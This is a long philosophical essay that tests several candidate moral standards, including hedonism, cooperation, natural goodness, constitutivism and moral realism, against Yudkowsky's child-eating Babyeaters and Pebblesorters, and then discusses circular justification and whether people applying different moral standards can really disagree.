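The simplest way to define a moral standard without approval is to list good things. In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness, health, happiness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation. A good reputation consists of other people's opinions, but those opinions don't make the other items good.

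The Babyeaters do badly on Frankena's list because every child they eat loses a life that could have contained most of the things on it. They do well in some respects, since they have friendship and honour, and their tribes have not fought one another since they all accepted the scientific method, though they still execute heretics. The list has no weights, so nobody can calculate whether the peace makes up for the deaths. But the Babyeaters could now limit their numbers by having fewer children, so it is hard to find anything on the list that requires them to keep eating the children they have.

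Someone could have written this list before consulting anyone, but, as with the list that included music and jokes, only human values would have given her a reason to choose these items. A Babyeater philosopher might have included knowledge, friendship and honour, as Frankena did, but started with sacrifice and the courage to eat one's young, so his list would differ from the human one on the point in dispute.

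Yudkowsky answers the charge that the choice is arbitrary with the example of Clippy, a machine that wants only paperclips. He says that an arbitrary aim is one that lacks justification. By the standards people use to judge justifications, preserving life has a great deal of justification and filling the universe with paperclips has none. Clippy would notice that preserving life doesn't produce paperclips, but that doesn't make preserving life arbitrary. This answer should reassure someone who already judges justifications as humans do. It doesn't make the choice of list independent of human concerns, because Yudkowsky's idea of justification comes from the same source as the list. He also accepts that facts about what is justified have no influence on Clippy, which doesn't compute them, so he claims no authority over such agents.

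John Finnis, an Australian legal philosopher, defended one item on such lists without appealing to anyone's tastes. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), he argued that seriously denying that knowledge is worth having is self-defeating, because the person who denies it offers his own conclusion as worth knowing. A Babyeater who argued against knowledge would defeat himself in the same way. But this shows at most that people who argue must value some knowledge. It doesn't show that they must value children's lives, since nobody contradicts himself in this way by arguing that those lives have no value.

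### The badness of pain

A defender of the list could shorten it to something that every creature capable of feeling seems to recognise. In *The Feeling of Value* (2016), the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that we learn what goodness and badness are from pleasure and pain. On her view, when a man burns his hand, the badness is part of how the burn feels, not a judgement he adds to a neutral sensation. Neil Sinhababu also defends hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. He thinks we can notice that pleasure is good by attending to it, just as we can notice that lemon yellow is bright by attending to our experience of it. He trusts this method more than other ways of forming moral beliefs, because people who use the others disagree so much.

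An acquaintance whom Yudkowsky quotes in *By Which It May Be Judged* similarly thought that the badness of agony and despair is part of the experience itself, so only a being with no experiences at all could fail to prefer heaven to hell. If he is right, a Babyeater child learns that something bad is happening to it without consulting humans or its parents, and any creature that had suffered could have stated the standard before humans existed.

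Street suggested that the badness of pain depends on whether the sufferer wants it to stop. If so, the relevant wish is the child's, so the standard would still be independent of human approval. It is harder to explain why the child's pain should matter to a parent who feels only joy. A hedonist can reply that pain simply feels bad, rather than bad for a particular person, so it is equally bad wherever it occurs. But the parent can't check this by examining her own feelings, because the child's pain isn't among them. She needs an argument that other people's pain counts, and the method Sinhababu recommends doesn't provide one.

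Hedonism also condemns the suffering and not the eating, which can lead to strange results. Suppose each child that the adults eat has enjoyed 100 units of pleasure in its short life and suffers 10 units at the end. For the 99 children of one parent, the total is:

99 × (100 − 10) = 8,910

If the parent had chosen to have only one child, the other 99 would never have existed to feel pleasure or pain. If their pleasure outweighed their pain, a hedonist who adds up everyone's feelings would have to say that the Babyeaters do better to have a hundred children and eat 99 than to have one. If each of the 99 felt 100 units of pleasure and 150 of suffering, the total would be 99 × (100 − 150) = −4,950, and the practice would be wrong. Some hedonists avoid the conclusion that having a hundred is better by not counting the pleasures of individuals who need not have existed. But they must still say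 that anaesthetizing the children would remove a good part of what is wrong with eating them.

### What makes cooperation work

Many of the things on Frankena's list, such as friendship, fairness and peace, help people live and work together. Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, base a moral standard on this. Some of the sets of norms that a group could adopt would make cooperation more profitable and more stable than others, depending on the size of the group and how its members live. On their view, true moral claims are the rules that belong to the best of these sets, or to sets nearly as good. People's opinions of a set of norms don't make it work.

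Sterelny and Fraser don't expect ordinary moral beliefs to match this standard closely. They compare these beliefs with ancient astronomy. Sailors who thought the sun was a planet could still navigate at night because they recognised real patterns in the sky. Similarly, people may learn which norms help them get along while explaining those norms by myths about purity or the gods. Sterelny and Fraser use the comparison to argue that moral thinking can be partly right. They also say that some of it has other functions, such as marking who belongs to the group.

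Oliver Scott Curry, who studies the evolution of cooperation, takes a related view in *Morality as natural history* (2005). It concludes that moral philosophy should become a branch of natural history, and defends this against the charge that it wrongly derives values from facts. Curry later divided morality into seven kinds of cooperation: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. According to the University of Oxford's *About the Lab*, his research found all seven across cultures, and a computer analysis of records from 196 further societies supported the finding. This is good evidence that human moralities have something in common, but it can't show that cooperation is the right standard for other species, because it concerns what humans value.

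Cooperation among the Babyeaters' ancestors depended on eating children. Suppose ten parents put 1,000 children into a pen with only enough food for ten. If the adults eat none of them, all the children starve. If each parent eats 99 of its own, ten grow up. Any one parent would gain by hiding a second child, but if several did this, the food would run out again. So the tribe needs a norm that every parent must eat most of its children, and it must punish parents who refuse. Without any way to have fewer children, the tribe might have found no better norm, and by Sterelny and Fraser's standard it would then have been true that parents ought to eat most of their young.

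Their descendants could do better, since they can limit births. Even so, it isn't clear that they should stop eating children. They have no concept of forgiveness, and their feelings about honour and friendship developed from the feelings that enforced the practice. The ship's psychologist predicts that if humans convinced them they had done something terrible, they would hunt one another down until none were left. The best set of norms for them might exclude eating children, but they might not survive the change.

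Sterelny and Fraser discuss a milder problem of this sort, raised by a reader who suggested that the best set of norms for some group might permit cruelty. They reply that "cruel" is already a moral word, but that it isn't hard to imagine that a norm allowing people to take pleasure in others' pain could belong to such a set, because it might encourage them to punish bullies and freeloaders. This reply is consistent, but it means that Sterelny and Fraser can't promise to condemn everything that humans find appalling.

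The children do badly by this standard because they have little to offer and can't retaliate. But Sterelny and Fraser say that the profits of cooperation should be "appropriately distributed". If this means giving everyone who could disrupt the arrangement enough to keep the peace, the Babyeaters may leave the children out. If it means giving everyone a fair share, the children have grounds for complaint, but the standard then relies on an idea of fairness that doesn't come from the facts about cooperation. Similarly, if people "profit" when they get more of what they want, the wording includes preferences after all.

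Sterelny and Fraser claim little authority for their standard. They regard morality as a version of prudence, since most people usually do better if others can trust them. Many people don't cheat even when they would benefit from it, because their commitment is "ballistic", a term taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. An honest person doesn't reconsider whether each promise is worth keeping, just as someone who has thrown a ball doesn't keep deciding where it should go. Sterelny and Fraser accept that moral facts motivate people only because of how human personalities have evolved. An agent who lacked these dispositions and could cheat safely would have no reason to comply with the standard.

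Millum (2008), in *A Biological Alternative to Moral Explanations*, also uses the biological function of morality to identify something natural that could explain what some realists want moral facts to explain. But even a complete explanation of why people keep promises would not give such an agent a reason to keep his own.

### What a living thing needs

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the English philosopher Philippa Foot argues that facts about living things can support moral judgements more directly. An oak with shallow roots, she says, is defective because oaks need deep roots to stay upright, whatever a forester may want from it. A wolf that shares the pack's food but never joins the hunt is defective because wolves live by hunting together. Humans depend on promises, teaching and care for the sick, so Foot thinks a person who breaks promises is defective in much the same sense. A zoologist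 could find out what oaks, wolves and humans need without asking what any human approves of.

The zoologist would probably conclude that, among the early Babyeaters, a parent who spared its children was like the wolf that doesn't hunt. She wouldn't take the deaths alone as a sign that something had gone wrong, since most acorns never become oaks. Rosalind Hursthouse, who developed a similar view in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), assesses social animals by how well their traits serve four ends:

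- the survival of the individual
- the continuance of the species
- freedom from pain and the enjoyment of characteristic pleasures
- the good functioning of the group

Eating most of the young was painful and disastrous for those eaten, but it helped the group and the species. Biology alone doesn't determine how to weigh these results.

Foot could answer that the Babyeaters, like humans, can think about how to live. Now that they can have fewer children, a merciful parent no longer endangers the tribe, so mercy need not be a defect. That is plausible, though their society still depends on the feelings that punish mercy. Either way, whether mercy is a defect depends on what Babyeaters need. A human mother who ate her children would be defective even if every Babyeater who did so was an excellent Babyeater. Foot's standard lets us criticise an individual wolf, human or Babyeater, but not a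 whole species' way of life.

Critics also doubt that biology alone determines which traits are virtues. Humans nurse the sick, but they also make war and favour their relatives, and a zoologist would record all of this. A philosopher who counts nursing as part of human goodness and war as a failure of it may be choosing the parts of human nature she already admires. Foot can reply that she is asking what humans need for their lives to go well, not which behaviours are common, and that people need care more than they need wars. The reply is reasonable, but it moves the dispute to what counts as a life going well, since a conqueror who died rich and surrounded by his grandchildren might think that his life had gone very well.

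John McDowell questioned the authority of such facts by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf learns that wolves need to hunt together, but it can still ask why it should join the hunt when it could stay behind and get some of the meat anyway. Foot answers that people who understand why promises matter in human life already have a reason to keep them, and that it is a mistake to demand a further reason to do what practical reason requires. If she is right, the authority comes from practical reason and not from biology alone.

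### What every agent must accept

Immanuel Kant thought that the moral law applied to every rational being, not only to humans. Constitutivism is the attempt to derive norms from the nature of action or agency, so that any being that acts must accept them. The Babyeaters make plans, test hypotheses and build starships, so such norms would apply to them too. If constitutivism succeeds, someone could state the moral standard without asking humans or Babyeaters what they care about, and both would have to accept it.

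The American philosopher Alan Gewirth gave one of the most detailed arguments of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978).

1. Anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as worth pursuing.
2. She needs freedom and some basic well-being to pursue any purpose at all.
3. So she must hold that other people ought not to take these from her, which is to claim a right to them.
4. The only ground she can give for this claim is that she is an agent with purposes.
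5. So she must accept that every other agent with purposes has the same right.

A child that runs away from its parents has a purpose, so by this argument a parent that eats the child denies it a right that the parent must claim for itself. Many critics reject step 3. A Babyeater can want very much to stay alive, and fight anyone who threatens it, without thinking its attackers are doing wrong. An adult might even say the tribe would have been right to eat it when it was small.

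Other constitutivists begin with what makes something an action. Christine Korsgaard argues that when people act, they make themselves into unified agents who follow principles instead of acting on one impulse after another. She thinks this commits them to valuing humanity in others as well as in themselves. J. David Velleman holds that action aims at intelligibility, so agents do what makes sense to them. By that standard alone, the Babyeaters seem to have done nothing wrong, because eating their children makes sense to them. *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) acknowledges that some critics think what all agents have in common is too minimal to support substantial moral norms.

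David Enoch's objection applies even if a constitutivist can derive such norms. In a 2006 paper, he compares agency with chess. A person is playing chess only if she is trying to checkmate her opponent, so there is a correct way for her to move. But if the building is about to collapse, knowing the correct move doesn't give her a reason to stay and make it. Enoch then imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is essential to agency. If a constitutivist tells the shmagent that nobody can act without this aim, she replies that she is happy to perform "shmactions" instead. Enoch concludes that the norms of agency have authority only over those who have a reason to be agents, and that the norms can't supply that reason.

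Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, agency includes all other activities, since anyone who plays a game, runs a shop or joins a choir is acting. Second, a chess player can stop playing to consider whether chess is worth playing, but nobody can stop being an agent to consider whether to be one, because weighing reasons is itself an exercise of agency. A shmagent who sincerely wants a reason is therefore already behaving as an agent.

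Ferrero calls this the inescapability of agency. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, objects that people escape agency every time they fall asleep. They have to act in order to leave it deliberately, but that doesn't make it inescapable, just as Silverstein isn't trapped in his office because he has to do something there before he can leave. He defends constitutivism on different grounds. An agent can sensibly ask whether to go on being one, as a soldier does when he considers throwing himself on a grenade to save his comrades, and the norms of agency may support doing so. But in Silverstein's view it makes no sense to ask for reasons from outside an agent's point of view, so Enoch's question doesn't show that constitutivists have failed to explain anything.

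*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had any reason to be an agent. A man may have had no particular reason to become a father, but he still has a reason to give his daughter breakfast.

These replies are fairly persuasive against a shmagent who joins in the argument, but they are less helpful to the crew of the spaceship. If the aim that makes someone an agent is one that nobody can deliberate without, the Babyeaters already have it and still eat their children. If the aim is demanding enough to rule out eating children, the Babyeaters may be shmagents, who deliberate much as humans do but lack that aim. The crew would then have to explain why the Babyeaters should acquire it.

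### Moral facts that reduce to nothing else

G. E. Moore, the British philosopher Derek Parfit and Enoch all held that some facts about what is good, or about what people have reason to do, can't be reduced to facts about pain, cooperation, biology or agency. Parfit thought nobody could define "a reason" in other terms, and that the best way to explain it was by examples, such as the reason everyone has to want to avoid agony. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays or agony, but he seems to be making a mistake. If he is, his preferences don't determine what he has reason to do.

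Enoch added an argument from deliberation. Someone choosing between identical cereal packets just picks one, but someone deciding whether to give up her career to look after her mother tries to find the right answer. Enoch thinks people can't avoid deliberating in this second way, and that this entitles them to believe in the facts they are looking for, much as physicists are entitled to believe in electrons because their best theories need them.

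If there is an irreducible fact that eating children is wrong, every Babyeater is mistaken, however long they all reflect. Neither the wording of this standard nor the choice of it depends on human preferences, since the correct standard is whichever one the facts support. But "Do what the independent moral facts require", which someone could have stated before humans existed, forbids nothing specific until those facts are identified. To identify them, Parfit appeals to what seems obvious about agony, and a Babyeater philosopher could appeal to what seems obvious about sacrifice. Street raised the difficulty of how either of them could know that he was right.

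People who want an independent standard often want it for its authority. Carlsmith discusses C. S. Lewis, who argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that cultures everywhere have recognised a single objective moral law, which he called the Tao. Lewis described a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on what he takes to be true, but if he only finds it useful for young men to think so, he is treating his son as a poultry-keeper treats hens. Lewis concluded that without objective values, anyone who shapes other people's values is a tyrant who imposes his own will.

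By that reasoning, humans who forced the Babyeaters to change would be tyrants unless an objective law forbade eating children. Carlsmith agrees that realists can claim a kind of authority over others more easily than their opponents can. But Babyeater parents already impose their will on children who scream at them to stop, so a human crew that left the parents alone would not prevent tyranny.

Clarke-Doane, who doubts that independent facts could settle what to do, discusses Williamson's reply to Street. Street described two communities that use "good" for different properties, and thought that no independent standard determined which use was better. Williamson answers that both communities may still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. If so, when humans say that sparing children is good and Babyeaters say, in their own language, that eating them is good, both may be right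 about the property each has in mind.

Clarke-Doane accepts this. But suppose we ought to kill one person to save five. There is another property, which he calls "ought-twin", and we ought-twin not to kill the one. Someone who knows both facts still has to decide which to act on. Learning that she ought to do what she ought to do doesn't help her, because she also ought-twin to do what she ought-twin to do.

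Williamson suggests that one of two such properties might be more natural, just as being made of gold is more natural than being either gold or a teapot. Clarke-Doane replies with an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Suppose one community's word for "tasty" happens to pick out only foods that contain a certain chemical element, while another community's word picks out a jumble of foods. The first word refers to a more natural property, but that doesn't mean its users have better taste in food.

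A realist could also deny that there is anything left to decide, because to ask what to do is just to ask what one ought to do. Clarke-Doane answers that someone who cared about ought-twin could say the same of ought-twin. He thinks deliberation ends with an intention or commitment, not another fact. He seems right, since people who know what they ought to do often fail to make up their minds. But this may not show that the facts lack authority. A driver who knows that the law requires her to stop at a red light still has to decide whether to stop, and the law applies to her while she is deciding. Clarke-Doane could ask what authority the law has over her if she doesn't care about it and no policeman is watching.

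He also doubts that people need such facts in order to decide what to do. Someone who sees a child drowning needs to know that she can reach him and that he will die if she doesn't, but she doesn't also need to know that rescuing him would be good. This part of his argument counts against the practical importance of moral facts. The rest counts equally against any theory that says moral judgements state facts, including facts about pain or cooperation, because someone could know those facts and still have to decide whether to be guided by them.

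### Comparing the six standards

The table below is this report's assessment of the arguments in this section, not a published result of any of these philosophers. "Yes" means that the standard is independent of human preferences in that respect, and "disputed" means that there are serious arguments on both sides. Several of the philosophers would contest their own rows.

| Standard | Wording | Choice | Authority | Is it wrong to eat the children? |
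|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankena's list | yes | disputed, probably no | no | yes |
| Pleasure and pain | yes | disputed | disputed | if the suffering outweighs the pleasure |
| Cooperation | disputed | disputed | no | perhaps not for the early farmers; disputed for their descendants |
| Flourishing of a kind | yes | disputed | disputed | probably not for the early farmers; disputed for their descendants |
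| Requirements of agency | yes | yes, if every agent must accept them | disputed | disputed; yes if Gewirth is right |
| Irreducible moral facts | yes | yes, if there are any | disputed | only if one of the facts forbids it |

Cooperation and flourishing are the standards that a zoologist could apply without any moral intuitions, but they are also the most likely to excuse the early Babyeaters. Hedonism would excuse even their descendants if the children were happy enough and died quickly. Frankena's list gives the verdict that humans want, but it depends on human preferences because it is a list of things humans want. Gewirth's argument gives a firm verdict that doesn't depend on human reactions, but only if a Babyeater that wants to live must also claim a right to live.

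A philosopher who dislikes one of these verdicts might change the standard. A hedonist could add a rule against killing, and a cooperation theorist could require that children get a fair share. These changes may be improvements, but if the only reason for them is that the original verdict horrifies human readers, then human reactions determine the standard, even though its wording doesn't mention them. The hedonist might instead learn that the children spend years dreading the day when the adults will come for them, and conclude that they suffer far more than she had thought. If she then condemns the Babyeaters, she does so by the same standard as before.

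## Judging human values by human values

A philosopher who rejects a moral standard because it would excuse the Babyeaters is testing that standard against her own values. If asked why she trusts those values, she may answer that they favour kindness and fairness, but these are the values she was asked to justify. This is the justificatory circle, and people who believe in an independent standard face it too.

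### Where the questions stop

Refusing to answer questions about our reasons is dangerous, even if it might seem simpler. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Meaning of Right* with a man who tells a stranger that she should give him her wallet because he would then have her money, and he should have her money. To avoid losing her wallet, she has to ask why he should have her money, and in fairness she has to let other people question her reasons too.

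Her reasons could go on forever, stop somewhere, or return to one she has already given. Yudkowsky points out that an endless series would not satisfy anyone, since people could ask why she relied on that series and not another. If she stops at a reason she can't support, she is in the same position as the man who wants the wallet. Yudkowsky therefore accepts that moral justification is circular, and tries to show that this is a less serious problem than people fear.

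Yudkowsky first argues that someone who complains that human beings aren't very nice is a human being using a human idea of niceness. When he was younger, he thought he knew nothing about morality. He now wishes he had asked himself how he knew that morality wasn't just obeying Emperor Ming, the villain of the *Flash Gordon* comics. If he had really known nothing, he would have had no grounds for ruling this out. By rejecting moral beliefs that nobody had justified, he had also assumed that moral beliefs need justification.

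This shows that nobody can have moral grounds for doubting all her values at once. It doesn't show that the values she keeps are sound, and a doubter can still use one human value to question the others. For example, most people think that nobody should be the judge in her own case, but humans are judging their own case when they ask whether human values are the right ones.

Humans have a good excuse for judging their own values, because they can't leave the judgment to anyone else without first deciding whom to trust. The United States Supreme Court had a similar excuse in 1980, when it decided a dispute about the pay of federal judges. Every judge who could have heard the case had a stake in the result, so the Court relied on the old principle that a judge with an interest may hear a case if nobody else can. But this excuse doesn't make humans impartial, and a judgment in favour of their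 own values won't persuade anyone who already doubted them.

### Using an intuition and mentioning it

The circularity would be much worse if people defended their values merely by pointing out that they had them. Yudkowsky argues that they don't have to, and borrows philosophers' distinction between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who says that Paris is crowded uses the word "Paris" to talk about the city, while someone who says that "Paris" has five letters only mentions the word.

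People can use an intuition in an argument or mention that they have it. A man who says his moral intuition is that interracial marriage is disgusting has mentioned an intuition. Yudkowsky replies that no general rule tells people to obey their intuitions. His own argument, that such a marriage hurts nobody, uses an intuition about harm without mentioning it. He doesn't add that he has this intuition and that everyone must obey intuitions, because that rule would equally support the other man's disgust.

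This means the argument, though still circular, includes more than "our values are right because they are ours". Someone who defends kindness can talk about the people it helps without mentioning her own psychology, just as the woman at the canal would explain that the man was drowning.

Yudkowsky thinks few people have a good reason to mention intuitions, and gives the example of programmers who do because they are studying how moral thinking works to build it into an AI. That seems too strict. A teacher who learns that she marks essays more harshly before lunch ought to think about her own reactions as well as the essays.

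The distinction also doesn't separate good arguments from bad ones. In 1965 a Virginia judge, Leon Bazile, refused to set aside Richard and Mildred Loving's conviction for interracial marriage. He wrote that God had put the races on separate continents and so did not intend them to mix; he didn't cite an intuition. Bazile was using his values just as Yudkowsky uses his, and to show that Bazile's argument was bad, one has to examine his claims about God and continents.

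### Induction that supports itself

People predict that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has always risen before. If someone asks why the future should resemble the past, answering that it always has also relies on the past as a guide to the future. David Hume made this problem famous in the eighteenth century. Yudkowsky discusses it in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008) and treats morality in much the same way.

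He doesn't accept every circular argument. Suppose a sheet of paper reads, "Everything on this sheet is true. A helium atom has a mass of 20 grams." Nobody could learn the mass of an atom by believing the sheet without observing anything. The argument for induction is different, because people have watched the sun rise and can explain how creatures who learn from experience came to exist. It uses the method it defends, but unlike the sheet, it doesn't assume its conclusion as a premise.

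Yudkowsky also distinguishes between refusing to examine an assumption and examining it with a mind that already depends on it. A believer may say that the Bible is the word of God because the Bible says so. He writes that people who lose their faith do so by noticing, while they still believe, that their prayers go unanswered, or that the voice that consoles them can't tell them the hundredth digit of pi. They don't empty their minds and start again. In *My Kind of Reflection*, he reports that a reader compared his view to the pan-critical rationalism of the philosopher W. W. Bartley, who thought a rational person should hold every belief open to criticism, including this one.

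The American philosopher William Alston studied a similar circle in perception. In 1986 he called an argument epistemically circular if it defends a source of beliefs with premises that people could have learned only by trusting that source. Suppose a woman tries to show that her eyesight is reliable by recording each object she seems to see, such as a cup or a door, and whether it is really there. After a hundred entries she has found no errors, but she checked each entry by looking.

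Alston thought that such an argument could still justify its conclusion if her eyes were in fact reliable. But he saw that a fortune teller could keep the same kind of record for her crystal ball and also get a perfect score, so nobody can use such records to decide which source to trust. In *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), Alston concluded that nobody had proved the senses reliable without circularity, but that it was still reasonable to go on using well-established ways of forming beliefs. He gave extra credit to a practice that supports itself in ways that might have failed, as sight does by keeping us from walking into doors.

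Moral thinking resembles both cases in that nobody can check it from outside, and people have to start from judgements they already make but can still discover that some of them are wrong. It is also as well established as induction, but it could go wrong in different ways.

Yudkowsky imagines somebody who is certain that a slip of paper drawn from a barrel each morning decides whether the sun will rise, and that the barrel holds a limited number of slips marked "yes". Suppose it began with ten slips marked "yes" and ten marked "no". After nine sunrises, one "yes" and ten "no" slips remain, so she thinks the chance of another sunrise is 1/11. Someone else thinks the sun has a fixed chance of rising each day, and began by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, his estimate after nine sunrises is (9 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 10/11. After ten sunrises, she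 is certain that the sun won't rise again, so when it rises on the eleventh morning, she knows she was wrong about the barrel.

She might refuse to learn from this. Yudkowsky describes minds that expect frequent events to stop happening. When asked why they keep using a method that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before. They are consistent, but every sunrise contradicts their prediction. No observation could contradict someone's belief that kindness matters in the same way. She may find that a kind act did harm, but she would need her values to criticise the act for that harm.

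Evolution also supports induction in a way it doesn't support morality. Yudkowsky asks whether most minds that had resolved their internal disagreements would be wrong about the world. He answers that most randomly generated minds might be, but human minds were not randomly generated, and natural selection would soon have removed creatures that learned nothing from experience. Because of Street's dilemma, a moral realist can't simply give the same answer about morality.

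On Yudkowsky's account, "right" refers to the moral standard itself, so the standard has nothing further to match. Someone who trusts induction could turn out to be wrong tomorrow, but Yudkowsky can't discover that his whole moral standard, correctly worked out, was wrong about right and wrong. A critic can then ask whether a completely different standard would have been equally protected from this kind of error.

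Some realists draw a stronger conclusion from the comparison. *Morality is Objective*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people's most basic beliefs are justified because they seem right. People believe that there is a table in front of them because they seem to see one, and they believe that a thing can't both be and not be a certain way because this seems impossible. A realist can say that if such appearances justify beliefs about tables and logic, they also justify the belief that torture is wrong. This is a reasonable way for one person to defend her moral beliefs, but it is less convincing if different moral beliefs seem just as right to other minds.

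### Pebbles and paperclips

Yudkowsky's Pebblesorters are minds of this kind. In *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* (2008), they can't say what makes a heap correct, but they argue about it much as humans argue about justice. Three thousand years ago their Great Leader Biko built a heap of 91 pebbles, and his followers copied it. Educated Pebblesorters later came to feel that 91 was incorrect, and they scattered every heap of 91, including Biko's original. Later two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, which ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, two numbers whose product is 1,957.

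Correct heaps are always prime, but 91 = 7 × 13 and 1,957 = 19 × 103. So Biko was wrong by the Pebblesorters' own standard, though all his followers agreed with him. Some of their philosophers, the Heap Relativists, are also wrong to claim that opinions about heaps just drift and that nothing makes 91 incorrect.

The Pebblesorters therefore have moral progress, or something very like it, and their standard isn't empty. But if someone asks them whether sorting pebbles is really worthwhile, they will judge by that standard and conclude that it is. Other minds also endorse their own values when they judge by them. A mind that values only paperclips will find that caring about paperclips leads to more paperclips, just as humans find that caring about people is good for people.

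One commenter on *Seq Rerun The Bedrock of Morality Arbitrary* stated this symmetry with three labels. An act is h-right if it meets the human standard, p-right if it meets the Pebblesorters' standard, and o-right if it meets an objective standard that binds both. It is h-wrong to torture someone to stop a heap being scattered, but this doesn't show that torture is o-worse than scattering pebbles. It is also h-wrong for humans to convert to the Pebblesorters' standard, and p-wrong for Pebblesorters to convert to ours. The commenter preferred to stay h-right and never find out what was o-right, in case the two were very different. This preference is odd if an o-right standard exists and has authority, because the commenter would then be choosing not to learn what they are bound to do.

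Yudkowsky and his defenders reply that humans and Pebblesorters are answering different questions. A commenter on *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps* points out that a human reader can see at once that a heap of eight is incorrect, and asks whether the reader will devote his life to building heaps of seven. He won't, and he isn't making a mistake about pebbles. The two species can agree on every fact, including which heaps are prime and which acts hurt people.

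ChrisHallquist (2013), in *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?*, asked LessWrong readers why Yudkowsky's essays had confused so many of them. A reader called Ishaan attributed the confusion to two meanings of "good". Yudkowsky uses the word for one particular standard, which includes love, pleasure and equality. Other people use it for whatever standard a creature applies to how everyone should act. In Yudkowsky's sense, the paperclip mind doesn't think paperclips are good. It could agree that killing is immoral and carry on killing, because it cares only about paperclips. In the other sense, it thinks paperclips are good and humans disagree. Ishaan thought both descriptions fitted the same facts.

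The reply removes one kind of symmetry between humans and Pebblesorters. If "right" has a definite meaning, a Pebblesorter's enthusiasm for heaps is no more evidence about what is right than a stamp collector's enthusiasm for stamps. Reading about the Pebblesorters therefore gives no one a reason to become less sure that torture is wrong.

But the symmetry returns when we ask why anyone should be guided by the moral question instead of the question about heaps. If "should" has its human meaning, the obvious answer is that people should do what is right. A Pebblesorter can give an equally obvious answer in its own language. In *Inseparably Right*, Yudkowsky denies that there is a third way to ask. He says that every use of "should" already contains a standard for choosing, so nobody can ask which standard they should use without relying on one.

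If he is right, the complaint that humans have no neutral reason to prefer their standard amounts only to the observation that there are no neutral reasons for anything. The Pebblesorters would have no neutral reason to prefer their standard either, but humans couldn't accuse them of a mistake. A human who stops a Pebblesorter from bulldozing a hospital to get at the gravel underneath can say that she is saving lives and that saving lives is right, but not that the Pebblesorter has overlooked a reason it had.

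This matters most to people whose own values are unusual. Manon de Gaillande, the reader who complained that Yudkowsky's speech would suit a paperclip mind just as well, wrote that she didn't care about some things most people care about but behaved as if she did. She had hoped for an argument that would persuade her to care, and was sure that Yudkowsky would rather change the paperclip mind's values than leave it alone. He can tell her that the things she doesn't care about are still good, but he can't give her a reason based on what she does care about unless some of her other values support caring about them.

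### Whether Bob and Sally disagree

It is easy to accept that humans and Pebblesorters are asking different questions, but harder to accept that two neighbours are. In the same discussion, a commenter called Roko objected that Yudkowsky had defined about six billion kinds of rightness, one for each person then alive. Another commenter, Richard, explained that this was a serious problem because any adequate theory of morality has to allow that Bob and Sally disagree when he says abortion is wrong and she says it isn't.

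Suppose Bob's word "wrong" means what Bob's function forbids, and Sally's means what hers forbids. If Bob's function forbids abortion and Sally's permits it, then Bob can say "abortion is wrong", Sally can say "abortion isn't wrong", and both are telling the truth. They don't contradict each other, just as two people on the telephone don't when one says "it's raining here" and the other says "it isn't raining here". Richard concluded that Yudkowsky wasn't analysing morality.

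A third commenter, Allan Crossman, wondered whether moral disagreement was special. Two children may argue about whether strawberry or chocolate ice cream is better, and think they disagree because they wrongly suppose the universe contains a fact about it. Perhaps Bob and Sally are making the same mistake. Yudkowsky can't happily accept this suggestion, because he wants ordinary moral arguments to make sense as they stand.

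Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons imagined a planet where people use "right" by a different standard, which raises a similar difficulty for other philosophers. They adapted the idea from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. If travellers from Earth heard the inhabitants call it "water", they would decide that the word meant something else there, not that the two planets disagreed about what water is.

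On Horgan and Timmons's Moral Twin Earth, people consider judgements of right and wrong very important and usually try to do what they call right. Suppose that people's moral judgements on Earth ultimately depend on the results of acts, while those on Twin Earth depend on duties that hold whatever the results. They differ because Twin Earthlings feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily. An Earthling says it is right to lie to spare a widow pain, and a Twin Earthling says it is wrong.

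Some naturalists, such as Richard Boyd, held that "good" refers to whatever natural properties regulate people's use of the word. By that theory, the two speakers are talking about different properties, as with water, and so don't disagree. Horgan and Timmons thought almost everyone would say that the speakers do disagree about what is right, and took this as evidence that the theory gets the meaning of moral words wrong. In 2016 Janice Dowell disputed this, arguing that English speakers' intuitions tell us little about the meanings of words in a language that nobody has ever spoken.

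One explanation of the intuition is that people use moral words to commend. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the English philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary among cannibals who apply their word for "good" to bold men who collect many scalps. The missionary applies the same word to meek and gentle people. Hare thought that they would understand each other and disagree, because both use the word to commend. Charles Stevenson, an American philosopher, had earlier distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. A couple who can't agree on where to have dinner may have no dispute about the facts, but they disagree in attitude because they want different things and can't both have them.

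This would allow Bob and Sally to disagree even if they apply different standards. But it would also allow humans to disagree with Pebblesorters, whose word for a correct heap guides nearly everything they do. Yudkowsky's defenders can't say that a shared job is enough for Bob and Sally to disagree but that Pebblesorters are merely asking a different question. If they say instead that people must share a standard to disagree about what is right, they need to show that Bob and Sally share one.

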